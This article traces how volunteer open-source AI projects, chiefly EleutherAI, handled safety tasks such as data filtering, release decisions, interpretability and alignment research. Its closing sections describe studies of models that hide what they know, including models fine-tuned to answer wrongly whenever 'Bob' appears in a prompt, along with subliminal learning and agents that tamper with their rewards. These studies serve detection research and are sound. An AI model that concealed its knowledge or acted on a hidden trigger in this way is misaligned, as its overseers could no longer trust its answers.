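# How volunteer open-source AI projects organized, divided and dropped safety work

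## Volunteer AI projects, safety work and the public record

A volunteer AI project is a group that builds AI models or datasets mostly with unpaid contributors who choose their own tasks. A company or a state may supply the computers and pay some of the staff. Several such groups formed between 2020 and 2023, when companies trained most of the largest language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) in private. The volunteers published code, data and trained models for anyone to use. Some also did safety work, meaning any task intended to reduce harm from a model or dataset. Examples include deleting phone numbers from training text and researching alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

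Four projects left enough records to trace individual safety tasks from proposal to outcome. EleutherAI began in July 2020 and aimed to make a public replica of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022). BigScience ran from January 2021 to a closing workshop in May 2022 (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022) and used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a multilingual model. LAION has published large datasets of captioned web images since 2021. Open Assistant, which LAION hosted from late 2022 until the project closed in 2023, set out to build an open chat assistant like ChatGPT.

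### How people make a language model

The work starts with gathering text, removing duplicates and junk, and checking the quality of what remains. Safety work at this stage means filtering out illegal or abusive material, finding and masking personal data such as names and email addresses, and asking who has rights to the text. Mistakes are hard to fix after training because nobody can simply delete one document from a finished model, and the sure remedy is to clean the data and train again.

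The next step is to train the base model. A program goes through the text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This takes a large cluster of processors weeks or months, and volunteers can do little for safety while it runs. Afterwards they can test the model for bias, check whether it repeats personal data, and decide whether to release it and on what terms.

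A base model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often conversations written by people. Safety work then consists of removing harmful examples and adding ones in which the assistant declines a dangerous request.

The last step, for projects that get so far, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to one prompt and people rank them. A second model learns to give each answer a score, so that the answers people preferred score higher, and developers then train the first model to score well. The safety question here is what the instructions tell the rankers to reward. Once the model is public, two more jobs open up: red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make it behave harmfully, and moderation of what users send in. (Some projects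 say "alignment" when they mean only fine-tuning and RLHF, which makes their lists of alignment tasks look longer than they are.)

### How volunteers come by their tasks

Nobody at EleutherAI assigned work. Phang and colleagues describe projects that start when a member wants to study a question or build a model. That member often runs the first experiments alone, recruits others once the project has some momentum, and then asks for a share of the group's computers and perhaps a separate chat channel. There is no formal membership. As a result, the group's main problem is that people who were keen at the start drift off, deliver late or never deliver.

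Open Assistant used an issue tracker, a public list of tasks and bugs, on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to LAION's contributor guide, volunteers could take any unassigned task in the "Todo" column. A volunteer commented on the issue with a short plan, and a project coordinator assigned it to them. The volunteer then sent a pull request, a proposed change to the code or data. Review ended when the volunteer had dealt with every blocking comment and at least one reviewer responsible for that part of the project had approved the change. Maintainers, the contributors who can accept changes and close issues, are the closest such a project has to managers. BigScience instead organized people into working groups, each with a name, a scope and one or more chairs.

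Maintainers can try to attract newcomers by labelling a task suitable for beginners "good first issue". According to GitHub's *Encouraging helpful contributions to your project with labels*, the label makes the site more likely to show the issue to people looking for something to work on. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3,300 labelled issues in popular software projects between July 2021 and June 2025. Newcomers sent a pull request for 27% of them, though regular contributors may have handled some of the rest. Maintainers merged 53% of the newcomers' requests over the whole period, but only 42% in the final year. A maintainer who labels a safety task will therefore probably not get a pull request from a newcomer, and may not merge one that arrives.

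### Commons-based peer production

The standard theory of why such arrangements work comes from the law professor Yochai Benkler. Economists since Ronald Coase had explained production by markets, where people respond to prices, and by firms, where they follow managers. The programmers who wrote the Linux operating system mostly did neither. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, called their method commons-based peer production, in which large numbers of people look through a shared pool of work, each picks a task, and nobody owns the result exclusively. He argued that this method has an information advantage, because volunteers know their own talent, interests and free hours better than a manager, who has to guess. But volunteers also misjudge themselves, so in his account practically every successful project has peer review or a statistical way to weed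 out bad contributions.

Benkler gave three conditions under which peer production thrives:

- The work is modular. It divides into components that people can produce independently of one another, at different times.
- Most components are small, so that someone with only a little motivation can still finish one. A mix of sizes is better still, because it also gives the keenest people something to do.
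- Integration is cheap. Integration covers both checking the quality of the pieces and assembling them. If it costs too much, it fails, or whoever does it has to take over the value of the common product, and then others lose their reason to contribute.

Benkler observed that novels do badly on these tests and encyclopedias do well. In software, the visible act of integration is a maintainer's decision to merge or reject a pull request, an example that *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) also uses. Benkler left open when peer production outperforms firms, and he did not argue that it would replace them or that it was always more efficient.

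Trained models seem to fit Benkler's conditions poorly. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million software repositories on GitHub with a similar number of model repositories on Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. The median software repository had 24 commits (saved changes), and the median model repository had 2. In model repositories published by organizations, 98.91% of the people who committed changes belonged to the publisher or to Hugging Face's staff. The ten practitioners they interviewed gave reasons for the limited collaboration that closely match Benkler's conditions. They said that nobody can assign separate layers of a network to separate groups. Reviewers cannot read a change to the weights and trace what it did, and a second training run rarely reproduces the first exactly. Even testing an improvement may need more computing power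 than an individual can pay for.

That evidence is strong for the model weights but weaker for the work around them. Groups upload finished models to Hugging Face, but volunteers did much of their work on data, tests and tools elsewhere, on GitHub and in chats and shared documents. Most safety work falls into this second category, and it varies widely, as a rough sorting by Benkler's conditions shows.

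| Safety task | Can people work separately? | Size of one piece | Cost of integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a model's answers | Yes | Minutes | Low; several people rank each answer and software combines the results |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Minutes to hours | Low to collect the faults, high to fix them if that needs new training |
| Detecting personal data | Yes, by language or type of data | Days | Moderate; each language needs test data and a competent reader |
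| Writing a bias test | Yes | Days to weeks | Low where a shared testing program exists |
| Moderating submissions | Yes | Minutes, but without end | Low per item, if somebody is always on duty |
| Filtering a whole training set | Partly | Weeks | High; it has to happen before training starts |
| Running RLHF | Only the ranking | Weeks on many processors | High |
| Alignment research | Sometimes | Months | High; few people can judge the result |

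So a volunteer group ought to be good at collecting rankings, faults and tests, and poor at the steps that turn them into a safer model. The three conditions also do not account for the harm a gap can do. An encyclopedia with a missing article is merely incomplete, but a privacy filter with rules for fifty languages does nothing for people whose language has no rule. Benkler expected large projects to correct for bad contributions through redundancy, with the outliers averaging out. That is right for rankings, but good rules for other languages do not make up for a missing one.

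The other is time. Akiki and colleagues explain that BigScience should have set rules for governing data first, then searched for sources, prepared the text and analyzed it, in that order. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so the groups did as much as they could in parallel, "with more or less success depending on the aspects". When deciding by consensus risked missing a deadline, Hugging Face often put in its own resources. It also employed one full-time and one part-time program manager for the project, so some of the integration was paid work. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have accomplished what it did without this support.

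*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes governing a shared resource from producing it. Deciding on a safety rule is likewise separate from implementing it. A group can agree unanimously that its dataset should contain no phone numbers and still have nobody to write the filter.

### The life of a task

In an invented example, a volunteer notices phone numbers in a sample of forum data and proposes issue 212, "Remove phone numbers from the forum data". A second volunteer claims it by commenting that she will write a detector, and a maintainer assigns it to her. The group has delivered the task once she sends in the detector, a maintainer merges it, and somebody runs it over the data before training. That last step is easy to overlook, but without it the phone numbers stay in the training data.

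Issue 212 could also end in several other ways. If someone who never saw it writes a second detector in another repository, the work is duplicated. If training starts on Friday and the detector is not ready, the maintainer may instead delete every post with more than seven digits in a row. The task is then substituted, meaning that a simpler measure has replaced the planned one, usually because of a deadline. This filter will delete some harmless order numbers and miss any phone number with spaces in it, but a crude filter that is ready in time may well be better than a good one that is a month late. If the project shuts down with the issue open and a successor project finishes the detector the following year, perhaps with the same volunteer, the task is transferred. The task is dropped only if it has no known finished result and no successor.

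A task can move from one of these outcomes to another. A substituted task often becomes a transferred one when a later project does it properly. The label "dropped" is always provisional because it rests on finding no evidence that the work continued.

### Reading trackers, chats and retrospectives

An issue tracker records who proposed a task, who claimed it and when it was closed, but a closed issue does not necessarily mean the work was done. GitHub's manual page *gh-issue-close* now lists completed, not planned and duplicate as the reasons for closing an issue, but the person closing it may choose carelessly, or a program may close it. Many projects run a "stale bot", a program that marks an issue or pull request as inactive after a set period and later closes it if nobody responds. GitHub's own stale bot closed inactive issues as "completed" unless a project had changed the setting.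 A volunteer developer proposed "not planned" as the default in GitHub's *Make not_planned the default close-issue-reason* (2022). While the proposal waited, it was also marked as stale, and someone had to comment to keep it open. A maintainer accepted the change that September.

Stale bots also affect some kinds of work more than others. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined pull requests in 20 large projects that had adopted a stale bot. In six of them, the bot intervened in more than half of all open requests in an average month. It intervened more in complex changes, changes from novices and those with lengthy reviews. A newcomer's attempt to add a privacy filter would fit this description fairly well. The projects closed more of their backlog in the first months after adopting the bot, but had considerably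 fewer active contributors afterwards. The timeline on an issue's page shows which account closed it, so a reader can tell a bot's closure from a maintainer's.

An issue that stays open may be just as misleading, since people finish work elsewhere and forget to update the issue. A claimed task that goes quiet doesn't prove that the volunteer gave up. Khatoonabadi and colleagues cite earlier research on five projects in which the main causes of abandoned pull requests were maintainers who did not respond and contributors who ran short of time or interest. When maintainers did not respond, the volunteer had done the work and was waiting for an answer. *The Secret Life of Bugs*, a field study of how software professionals coordinate when they fix bugs, found that histories extracted automatically from electronic records are incomplete and often wrong, even for simple bugs, because so much depends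 on what the people involved knew about each other and their organization.

Chat records fill some of that gap, but more for some groups than for others. EleutherAI held almost all its discussions in writing on Discord, a chat platform, in channels that anyone could join and search. It also had a few private channels for administration and some voice sessions, including alignment discussion groups. BigScience used an invitation-only Slack, a workplace chat service, which outsiders cannot read. LAION had a public Discord server, but according to Phang and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own group, it made heavy use of private threads and did a substantial part of its research on a second, private server. The absence of a topic from EleutherAI's public channels is therefore only weak evidence that the group didn't discuss it, and absence from LAION's is much weaker evidence.

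BigScience's chat was closed, but the project partly made up for this by keeping its working documents in a shared Google Drive folder that was readable by default. The comment threads help explain why people made particular choices. The documents themselves are mostly evidence of what people intended to do, and a plan that lists a name and a date can easily be mistaken for a record of completed work.

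Retrospectives, the accounts that members write when a project ends or reaches a milestone, are the easiest records to read and the most selective. The people who write them tend to be the ones who stayed. Phang and colleagues openly discuss volunteers who drifted away, but they do not say which tasks stopped when those volunteers left. At the end of BigScience, the organizers surveyed participants and received 24 responses. More than 1,200 people had registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. Almost 70% of the survey respondents said they would join a follow-up project, and none said they would not.

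## EleutherAI from 2020 to 2022: alignment as a discussion channel

EleutherAI grew out of a conversation on a programmer's Discord server in mid-2020. Connor Leahy, a regular there, had found a paper that seemed to make training very large models feasible for amateurs. He suggested, half joking, that the server's members try it, and another member told him to take the idea seriously. Leahy still had free access to TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, from an earlier project. EleutherAI (2021) wrote on its first anniversary that nobody had really expected to get far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. In July 2020 they opened their own server, LibreAI, and soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI now names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders.

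### Computers, volunteers and stalls

Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from fields outside machine learning, according to Phang and colleagues. They had TPUs before they had working code, and they struggled with the obscure, badly documented software library needed to use them. On January 2, 2021, Stella Biderman, one of the organizers, announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would supply more computing power, enough to train a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (another name for weights). In return, the group would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands. Biderman added that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

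Work stalled for ordinary reasons. The group finished its first two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then forgot about them for several months because members saw them as practice and cared more about the next, larger model. Black released them on March 21, 2021. A worldwide shortage of processors then delayed the larger model. In the meantime, Ben Wang and others wrote new code for the idle TPUs and trained GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The group finished the larger model in early 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of the original target.

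EleutherAI had plenty of volunteers but few with the skills it needed most. In *Get Involved*, a help-wanted page from the group's first year, the organizers asked above all for people who could implement deep learning systems. They pointed volunteers to the GitHub issues for GPT-NeoX, the code for the large model, and for a program that tests language models, but warned that they had "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks". Benkler's second condition, that most pieces of work be small, therefore failed early on for the model-building work that members most wanted to do. Safety tasks would have to compete for the same few skilled people.

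### What went into the Pile

The group's first large product was the Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, computer code and books. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) generally chose to document objectionable content and leave it in. They reasoned that the right training text depends on the use, and that people who train models should decide for themselves. They also thought researchers should address the problem by building models that could learn from a racist text without adopting its views, as a person can, rather than by changing the training set. They still left out a few sources because nobody yet knew how to build such models.

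Gao and colleagues put work into documenting the Pile. They ran a profanity detector over its English text and found the Pile as a whole less profane than the part taken from a general web crawl. They also counted which words tended to appear in the same sentence. "Military" and "criminal" were associated more with "he", and "married" and "sexual" with "she", while "radical" often appeared near "Muslim". Of the racial groups they checked, the words around mentions of black people were the most negative on average. They called this analysis preliminary and intended it to help users choose which components to train on.

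By Gao and colleagues' own strict test of consent, five of the 22 datasets did not comply with the host's terms of service and contained text whose authors had no chance to agree. Books3, about 100 GiB of books, came from a private file-sharing site that had no permission from the owners. Gao and colleagues argued that including such datasets did little extra harm because they already circulated widely. That argument is weaker for the YouTube subtitles, which the group had collected itself through an unofficial interface.

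Who decided what to exclude is less clear. *EleutherAI* (Thompson, 2021) reproduces one participant's recollections from a web forum. The participant had argued hard for including a copy of the erotic fiction site Literotica, and lost. The group also considered the US Congressional Record, because it had already included the proceedings of the European Parliament, but rejected it. A colleague told the participant in private messages that a record covering the decades of slavery, and a longer period when black people could not vote, would contain a great deal of extreme racism. This is one person's memory, but it fits with the paper, which acknowledges editorial decisions. It also means that at least one safety decision in this unusually open group was explained in private messages.

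Gao and colleagues promised two further documents, a datasheet and a data statement, which are standard forms for describing where a dataset came from and what it contains. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) published the datasheet a year later as *Datasheet for the Pile*. The group's April 2022 paper on its 20-billion-parameter model refers readers to the datasheet but cites no data statement, so this small task counts as dropped unless a copy turns up. EleutherAI has continued to work on the consent problem and now builds training datasets from openly licensed text, including the Common Pile.

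### The argument over release

Leahy had already faced a decision about whether to release a model. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but at first withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because of possible misuse. Leahy trained his own copy in about a week. He published a long essay about it on June 6, 2019, and announced on June 13 that he would not release the model.

The copy was poor. Leahy (2019), in *Addendum*, reported that on one text-prediction test, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He still held it back, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because "releasing it would undermine my overall message". His main aim was therefore to set an example. A year later he helped found a group whose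 purpose was to publish a model more than a hundred times larger.

EleutherAI explained its reasons for releasing large models in mid-2021, when GPT-Neo was already public. *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued mainly that safety researchers needed access to them. Some research, especially interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), requires the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. The group also thought the first transformative AI might be a scaled-up version of the same design. Because GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, EleutherAI considered models of that size safe enough to study, and it wanted researchers to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

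The group also argued that withholding models no longer achieved much. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper and showed that the method worked. OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best, and well-funded organizations in several countries had already trained comparable models. On disinformation, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with without banning it. But the group would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

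In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued for release more bluntly. They wrote that opponents of release were not proposing to stop using such models themselves, and that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with one. They cited seven works, made possible by earlier public releases, on the limits and ethics of language models.

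Critics objected that release also speeds up the development of more dangerous systems, before anyone knows how to align them. EleutherAI's members knew this objection well, and Gao and colleagues had stated it in the Pile paper. They replied that halting AI development was close to impossible and that alignment could only be solved by building and testing, but they accepted that their dataset might bring powerful AI closer. Black and colleagues also accepted the risk and judged that the benefits outweighed it. They wrote in their appendix that the model would probably add little to capabilities research for two reasons, but they did not list them. In a discussion under *How harmful are improvements in AI poll*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an EleutherAI member wrote that the best outcome would be for research on the group's models to produce alignment techniques that also work on superhuman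 systems. The commenter who replied agreed that the group's open model contributes to safety research.

EleutherAI's two main arguments are in tension. If anyone with money can build such a model, then release mostly helps people without money. These include safety researchers at universities, but also small companies, hobbyists and petty criminals. EleutherAI addressed the risk from criminals by assuming, without giving data, that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors do over 99% of the damage and have resources of their own. This assumption doesn't address the acceleration objection, which is about well-meaning companies and hobbyists whose products and improvements might speed up the field. CoreWeave's hopes about Microsoft's monopoly suggest that this concern was more than theoretical.

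The benefit is better documented than the downside because the papers are available to read. Later events have also supported the claim that secrecy would not last. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20. That does not settle whether a delay of a year or two would have been worthwhile in 2021.

### Three releases and their safety checks

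The decision to release GPT-Neo seems to have involved little deliberation at that point. Black announced on Discord that the weights had been sitting on the group's hard drives "for ages" and pointed people to a notebook for fine-tuning them. He mentioned no test for bias, toxic output or leaked personal data. Wang's announcement of GPT-J that June was similar. He compared its performance with GPT-3 models of about the same size and linked to a public web demo. A short chat message is weak evidence that nobody ran a safety test, but if anyone did, users did not learn of it from these announcements.

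GPT-NeoX-20B came with a long paper and a much fuller discussion of risk. Black and colleagues released the model under a permissive license, along with partly trained versions saved every 1,000 steps, so that researchers could study how a model changes during training. Outsiders who commented on drafts included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell wrote the part on alignment, which is in effect a research agenda for other people. Their proposals included reverse-engineering the model's inner workings, using what it had learned about human values to score the behavior of other systems, and having language models assist with alignment research.

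Black and colleagues compared the model with a rival model on 32 evaluations, and the benchmarks they describe cover language, mathematics and factual knowledge. They report no measurements of toxicity, social bias or leakage of personal data.

Black and colleagues also passed up a known privacy protection, which was to remove duplicate text from the training data. A model is more likely to reproduce text word for word if that text appears many times in its training set, and they cited research showing that deduplication reduces such leaks. They called this a compelling reason to deduplicate the data for any model in production use. But they judged deduplication mainly by whether it improved the model's performance. They had seen no effect at smaller scales and lacked the resources for large-scale comparisons, so they trained on the Pile without removing duplicates and planned to look into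 the question later.

EleutherAI's safety work on these releases therefore consisted mostly of deciding whether to publish at all. This was serious work, but a few people who knew the alignment literature well could do it in writing in their spare time. Testing for harm would have required somebody to choose the tests, run them on a large model and perhaps delay a release that everyone was waiting for. Phang and colleagues also acknowledged that, although the group considered major releases carefully, it talked in public and could not screen every conversation for dangerous ideas, so it relied on its members' discretion.

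### From one channel to many

EleutherAI's members discussed alignment on the server before the group had any alignment projects. EleutherAI later described these discussions as taking place in a single channel, #alignment, and scattered elsewhere, while members worked on other things. Its early public pages support that description. *About Us* introduced the group as a collection of researchers working to "open source AI research", with GPT-Neo as the flagship, and did not mention alignment. On January 18, 2021, EleutherAI (2021) listed four current projects: GPT-Neo, models that combine text with sound or images, a method for tracing training data through a model, and a study of how performance grows with size. The *Get Involved* page listed interpretability as a project with its own channel, but listed nothing under the name of alignment.

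The discussion still had effects. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who later helped to run the organization, credited the server with first getting him to think about AI safety. In mid-2021 members published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of the problem. The group, then about a year old, called this its first contribution to the wider alignment community. Thompson recorded that by August 2021 EleutherAI's description of itself put alignment first, ahead of scaling and open-source research.

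The single channel then became many, each for a different part of the subject. A series of blog posts on technical alignment came largely out of the server's conversations. Members also ran several reading groups, including one on interpretability and one for beginners that adapted a course by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The group's version of that course was still awaiting publication in October 2022. Reading groups suit volunteers because the work divides by the week, a missed session does no lasting harm, and nobody has to integrate the results, but while they train people, they do not by themselves make any model safer.

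EleutherAI has given two accounts of this period that are hard to reconcile. Phang and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that the group had had "a focus on AI alignment and other AI risks since its inception". In a post after the founders left, the group wrote that many core members had thought alignment important at first, but "it was not the primary focus". The LessWrong version of that post, *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI*, came from Curtis Huebner, one of the new leaders.

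For the first year, the evidence favors the later account. The project list, the help-wanted page and the early self-description all point to building models and datasets. Biderman similarly said in a statement to the US Senate that the founders started EleutherAI because they felt that keeping GPT-3 closed stifled innovation and research on its capabilities, limitations and biases. Phang and colleagues are right, more narrowly, that the worry about alignment was there early, as the discussion of AI timelines in the Pile paper shows. They were also explaining how EleutherAI differed from LAION and BigScience, where they saw little to no focus on technical alignment, so even a busy discussion channel was a notable difference.

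Part of the disagreement is about whether building models counts as safety work. On its first anniversary, EleutherAI wrote that safety research had always been "a primary motivation" and that building large models was a first step towards the research its members wanted to do. By that account, all work on GPT-NeoX was alignment work. But the same work would have produced the same model even if nobody in the group had cared about alignment, so the motive could show only in what people did with the model afterwards. Until 2022, members spent most of their effort on building the models.

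### The founders leave

By the end of the period, alignment had become the main concern of much of the leadership, and the founders left to work on it full time. In EleutherAI's *Year Two Preface*, published in early 2023, Leahy announced that he and Black were stepping down to focus on Conjecture, their new alignment company. He wrote that the alignment problem was still far from solved and that he was needed elsewhere. Gao went to OpenAI. Louis Castricato had meanwhile started CarperAI, a lab for training models on human feedback.

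The remaining leaders said the cause was that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour working week, which they called the biggest obstacle to what the group could achieve. They formed a non-profit institute to address this. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time.

The founders' departure probably increased the hours spent on alignment research, since people who had done it in the evenings now did it all day. But EleutherAI lost Gao and Leahy, two of the four people who wrote the alignment part of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. A volunteer group needs such people to judge whether a proposed alignment project is any good, and they are harder to replace than the lost hours. Leahy kept some connection to the group by joining the new institute's board.

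The founders left behind reading groups, channels and a list of promising research directions, but no unfinished alignment project that Conjecture or OpenAI is known to have taken over, so it is harder to call this a transfer of safety work in the sense of one group finishing what another began. They took their skills and contacts with them, and the models stayed public for anyone to study. Leahy has since moved further from building models. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. At EleutherAI, Biderman, Huebner and Purohit took charge of the new institute and promised more alignment and interpretability projects.

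## EleutherAI after its founders left: the alignment projects one by one

On May 3, 2023, Curtis Huebner set out EleutherAI's plans for alignment research in *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*. Part of the work already had volunteers and its own Discord channels. Some members were studying how language models change during training and from layer to layer, and others were building a game world for agents that can tamper with their own rewards. Huebner also listed four directions the group found promising: eliciting latent knowledge, testing proposed alignment schemes in practice, the theory of misspecified models, and verifiable computation.

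Members have since completed the studies of training, layers and latent knowledge. They built the game world, but there is no sign that they ran the alignment experiments they wanted it for. They have tested alignment schemes only as part of other work, and nobody seems to have started a project on misspecified models or verifiable computation.

### How the group chose projects

Huebner thought the field was too young for a grand plan. When somebody proposed a strategy, somebody else typically found a counterexample, and quite often the flaw was fundamental. EleutherAI would therefore pick projects one at a time and change course as it learned more. Volunteers and partners had to be enthusiastic about a project. The leaders had to believe that it would not increase existential risk from AI on balance, and they promised to check this even for projects that looked like pure alignment research.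 EleutherAI also had to be better equipped for the work than anyone else, or the work had to be interesting or important but neglected.

These conditions favor interpretability. Huebner considered it especially easy for machine learning researchers to take up, and EleutherAI had large models that it could open to anyone. But enthusiasm predicts whether a project will start better than whether anyone will finish it, and none of the conditions covers who will maintain the code once the first volunteers lose interest. The risk condition is hard to assess because Huebner gave no procedure for checking it and named no project that had failed it. The preference for neglected work also gives the group a good reason to leave a subject when others take it up, so a project that ended did not necessarily fail.

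### Paid staff

EleutherAI had nearly stopped by the middle of 2022. It later described a vicious circle in which its leaders left for jobs elsewhere, the remaining members worked mostly on other organizations' projects, and more people followed because they wanted to be where the activity was. Leahy and others had already found that people will not do boring work without pay. Biderman came to a similar view, that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

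She spent that summer planning a non-profit. To get people working on the Discord server again, she opened a channel for her own project and persuaded two well-known members to run their projects there too. She also helped current and former contributors find money to work for EleutherAI part time. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supported the revival. There was also less need for the group to build large models. GPT-NeoX-20B had been the largest freely available language model in February 2022, but by the end of the year it was tied for sixth, so members could leave that work to others and study the models instead.

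The institute incorporated in early 2023, funded by donations and grants. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and researchers at other institutions. The group's Discord server is still public, and the group makes little distinction there between employees and volunteers, but it asks people who only want to learn about AI research to mostly watch.

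The projects that lasted are mostly those that match a current team. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists an interpretability team of three, under Nora Belrose, which also covers open-weight safety and behavioral safety. Huebner and Purohit, who took charge alongside Biderman in 2023, are no longer listed, and the game project that Huebner led has no team.

### Models across training and across layers

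Pythia is a set of EleutherAI language models that lets researchers find out when a model developed a bias or memorized someone's address. They usually can't tell, because they get only the finished model. The models in Pythia's first version ranged from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI published copies saved at many points during training, along with the order of the training data. Researchers can find the point at which a model's behavior changed, look up the data it had just been trained on, and check whether a larger model changed at the same point.

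Biderman had pursued the idea for close to a year, and Hailey Schoelkopf and Purohit did much of the work to finish it. The group released the models on December 16, 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written in to say they were excited. EleutherAI had also offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B, but nobody had seriously requested them. Opening up one very large model had evidently not been enough to start this kind of research, and a range of smaller models that people could compare worked much better.

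Members first used Pythia mostly to look for the causes of memorization. This work took up a question the group had put off when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B without removing duplicate text. Members also studied how models learn social biases from their training data, and how the frequency of a fact in that data affects what a model knows. EleutherAI also lists later papers on whether memorization is predictable and on PolyPythias, a follow-up that compares fifty training runs.

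People still use the models. A 2026 project planned to fine-tune PolyPythias to study subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated text. For example, a model might pass on a liking for a certain animal through lists of numbers. A report under almost the same title, in EleutherAI's *Research Notes*, found that the effect persists across differences in the models' data, size and design, and that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. Of the projects on Huebner's list, Pythia is the clearest example of one that delivered. It also shows that building models could count as safety work at EleutherAI, since the group designed these models for the research.

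The tuned lens builds on the logit lens, an earlier technique from a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one yields a prediction. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's output straight to the model's final step, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have predicted at that stage. The tuned lens applies a small correction to each layer's output first, because earlier layers may represent information in a different form.

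Nostalgebraist, Igor Ostrovsky and Biderman developed the tuned lens early in 2022. Then Ostrovsky started a company, the others were busy, and the project sat unfinished. In the summer of 2022 it would have looked like a dropped project. Belrose, who had joined EleutherAI after a friend told her about the research in the Pythia channel, was given the job of finishing it, and the group had a paper on its website by March 2023. This was partly luck, but Biderman's plan of doing research where newcomers could see it had made such luck more likely.

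### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get information that a model has but may not report. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that asking the model is unreliable because a model that predicts human text will repeat human mistakes, and training on human ratings can make its answers less honest. Reading the information from the model's internal activity would help people catch a deceptive model and supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. EleutherAI's members discussed the problem from early on, and some won prizes or honorable mentions in a competition for proposed solutions.

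Belrose's work on the tuned lens grew into a group of projects on this problem. They built on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. The method uses a probe, a small program that takes the numbers inside a model and estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The probe sees many pairs, each made of a statement and its negation, but nobody tells it which one is true. If it gives the statement probability p and the negation probability q, training tries to make this quantity small:

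(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a total of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 0.25. The formula doesn't ensure that the true statement gets the higher number, so researchers still need a way to tell which end of the scale means "true". The method's success also varied a great deal between runs, datasets and models.

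In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the approach more reliable. Their method, VINC-S, looks for a single direction among the model's internal numbers along which scores vary widely across statements, paraphrases score alike, and a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It can also use some examples labeled true or false. The method combines these aims in one matrix and uses the matrix's leading eigenvector as the direction, which a computer can find quickly without long training.

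To test such methods, the researchers needed models that represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" is in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The paper's 12 datasets let researchers train a probe on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the models answer truthfully, and then test it on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Mallen and Belrose found that simple probes could recover the right answer when "Bob" was in the prompt, even for questions harder than any the probes were trained on.

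VINC-S did little better than simpler methods on this test. The team measured how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all layers, the best versions scored 0.648. A simple probe, which takes the difference between the average true example and the average false one, scored 0.63, and an older method scored 0.611. Rewarding opposite scores for a statement and its negation, one of the main ideas behind the method, made the results worse in this comparison. EleutherAI published the scores and called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

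The group produced a useful test and a negative result, but no solution. The test is limited because the researchers planted the errors themselves with a keyword, and a model that learned during ordinary training to give misleading answers might encode the correct ones less neatly. EleutherAI's later papers include a study of detecting anomalies inside the same quirky models and another on balancing the number of labels against their quality.

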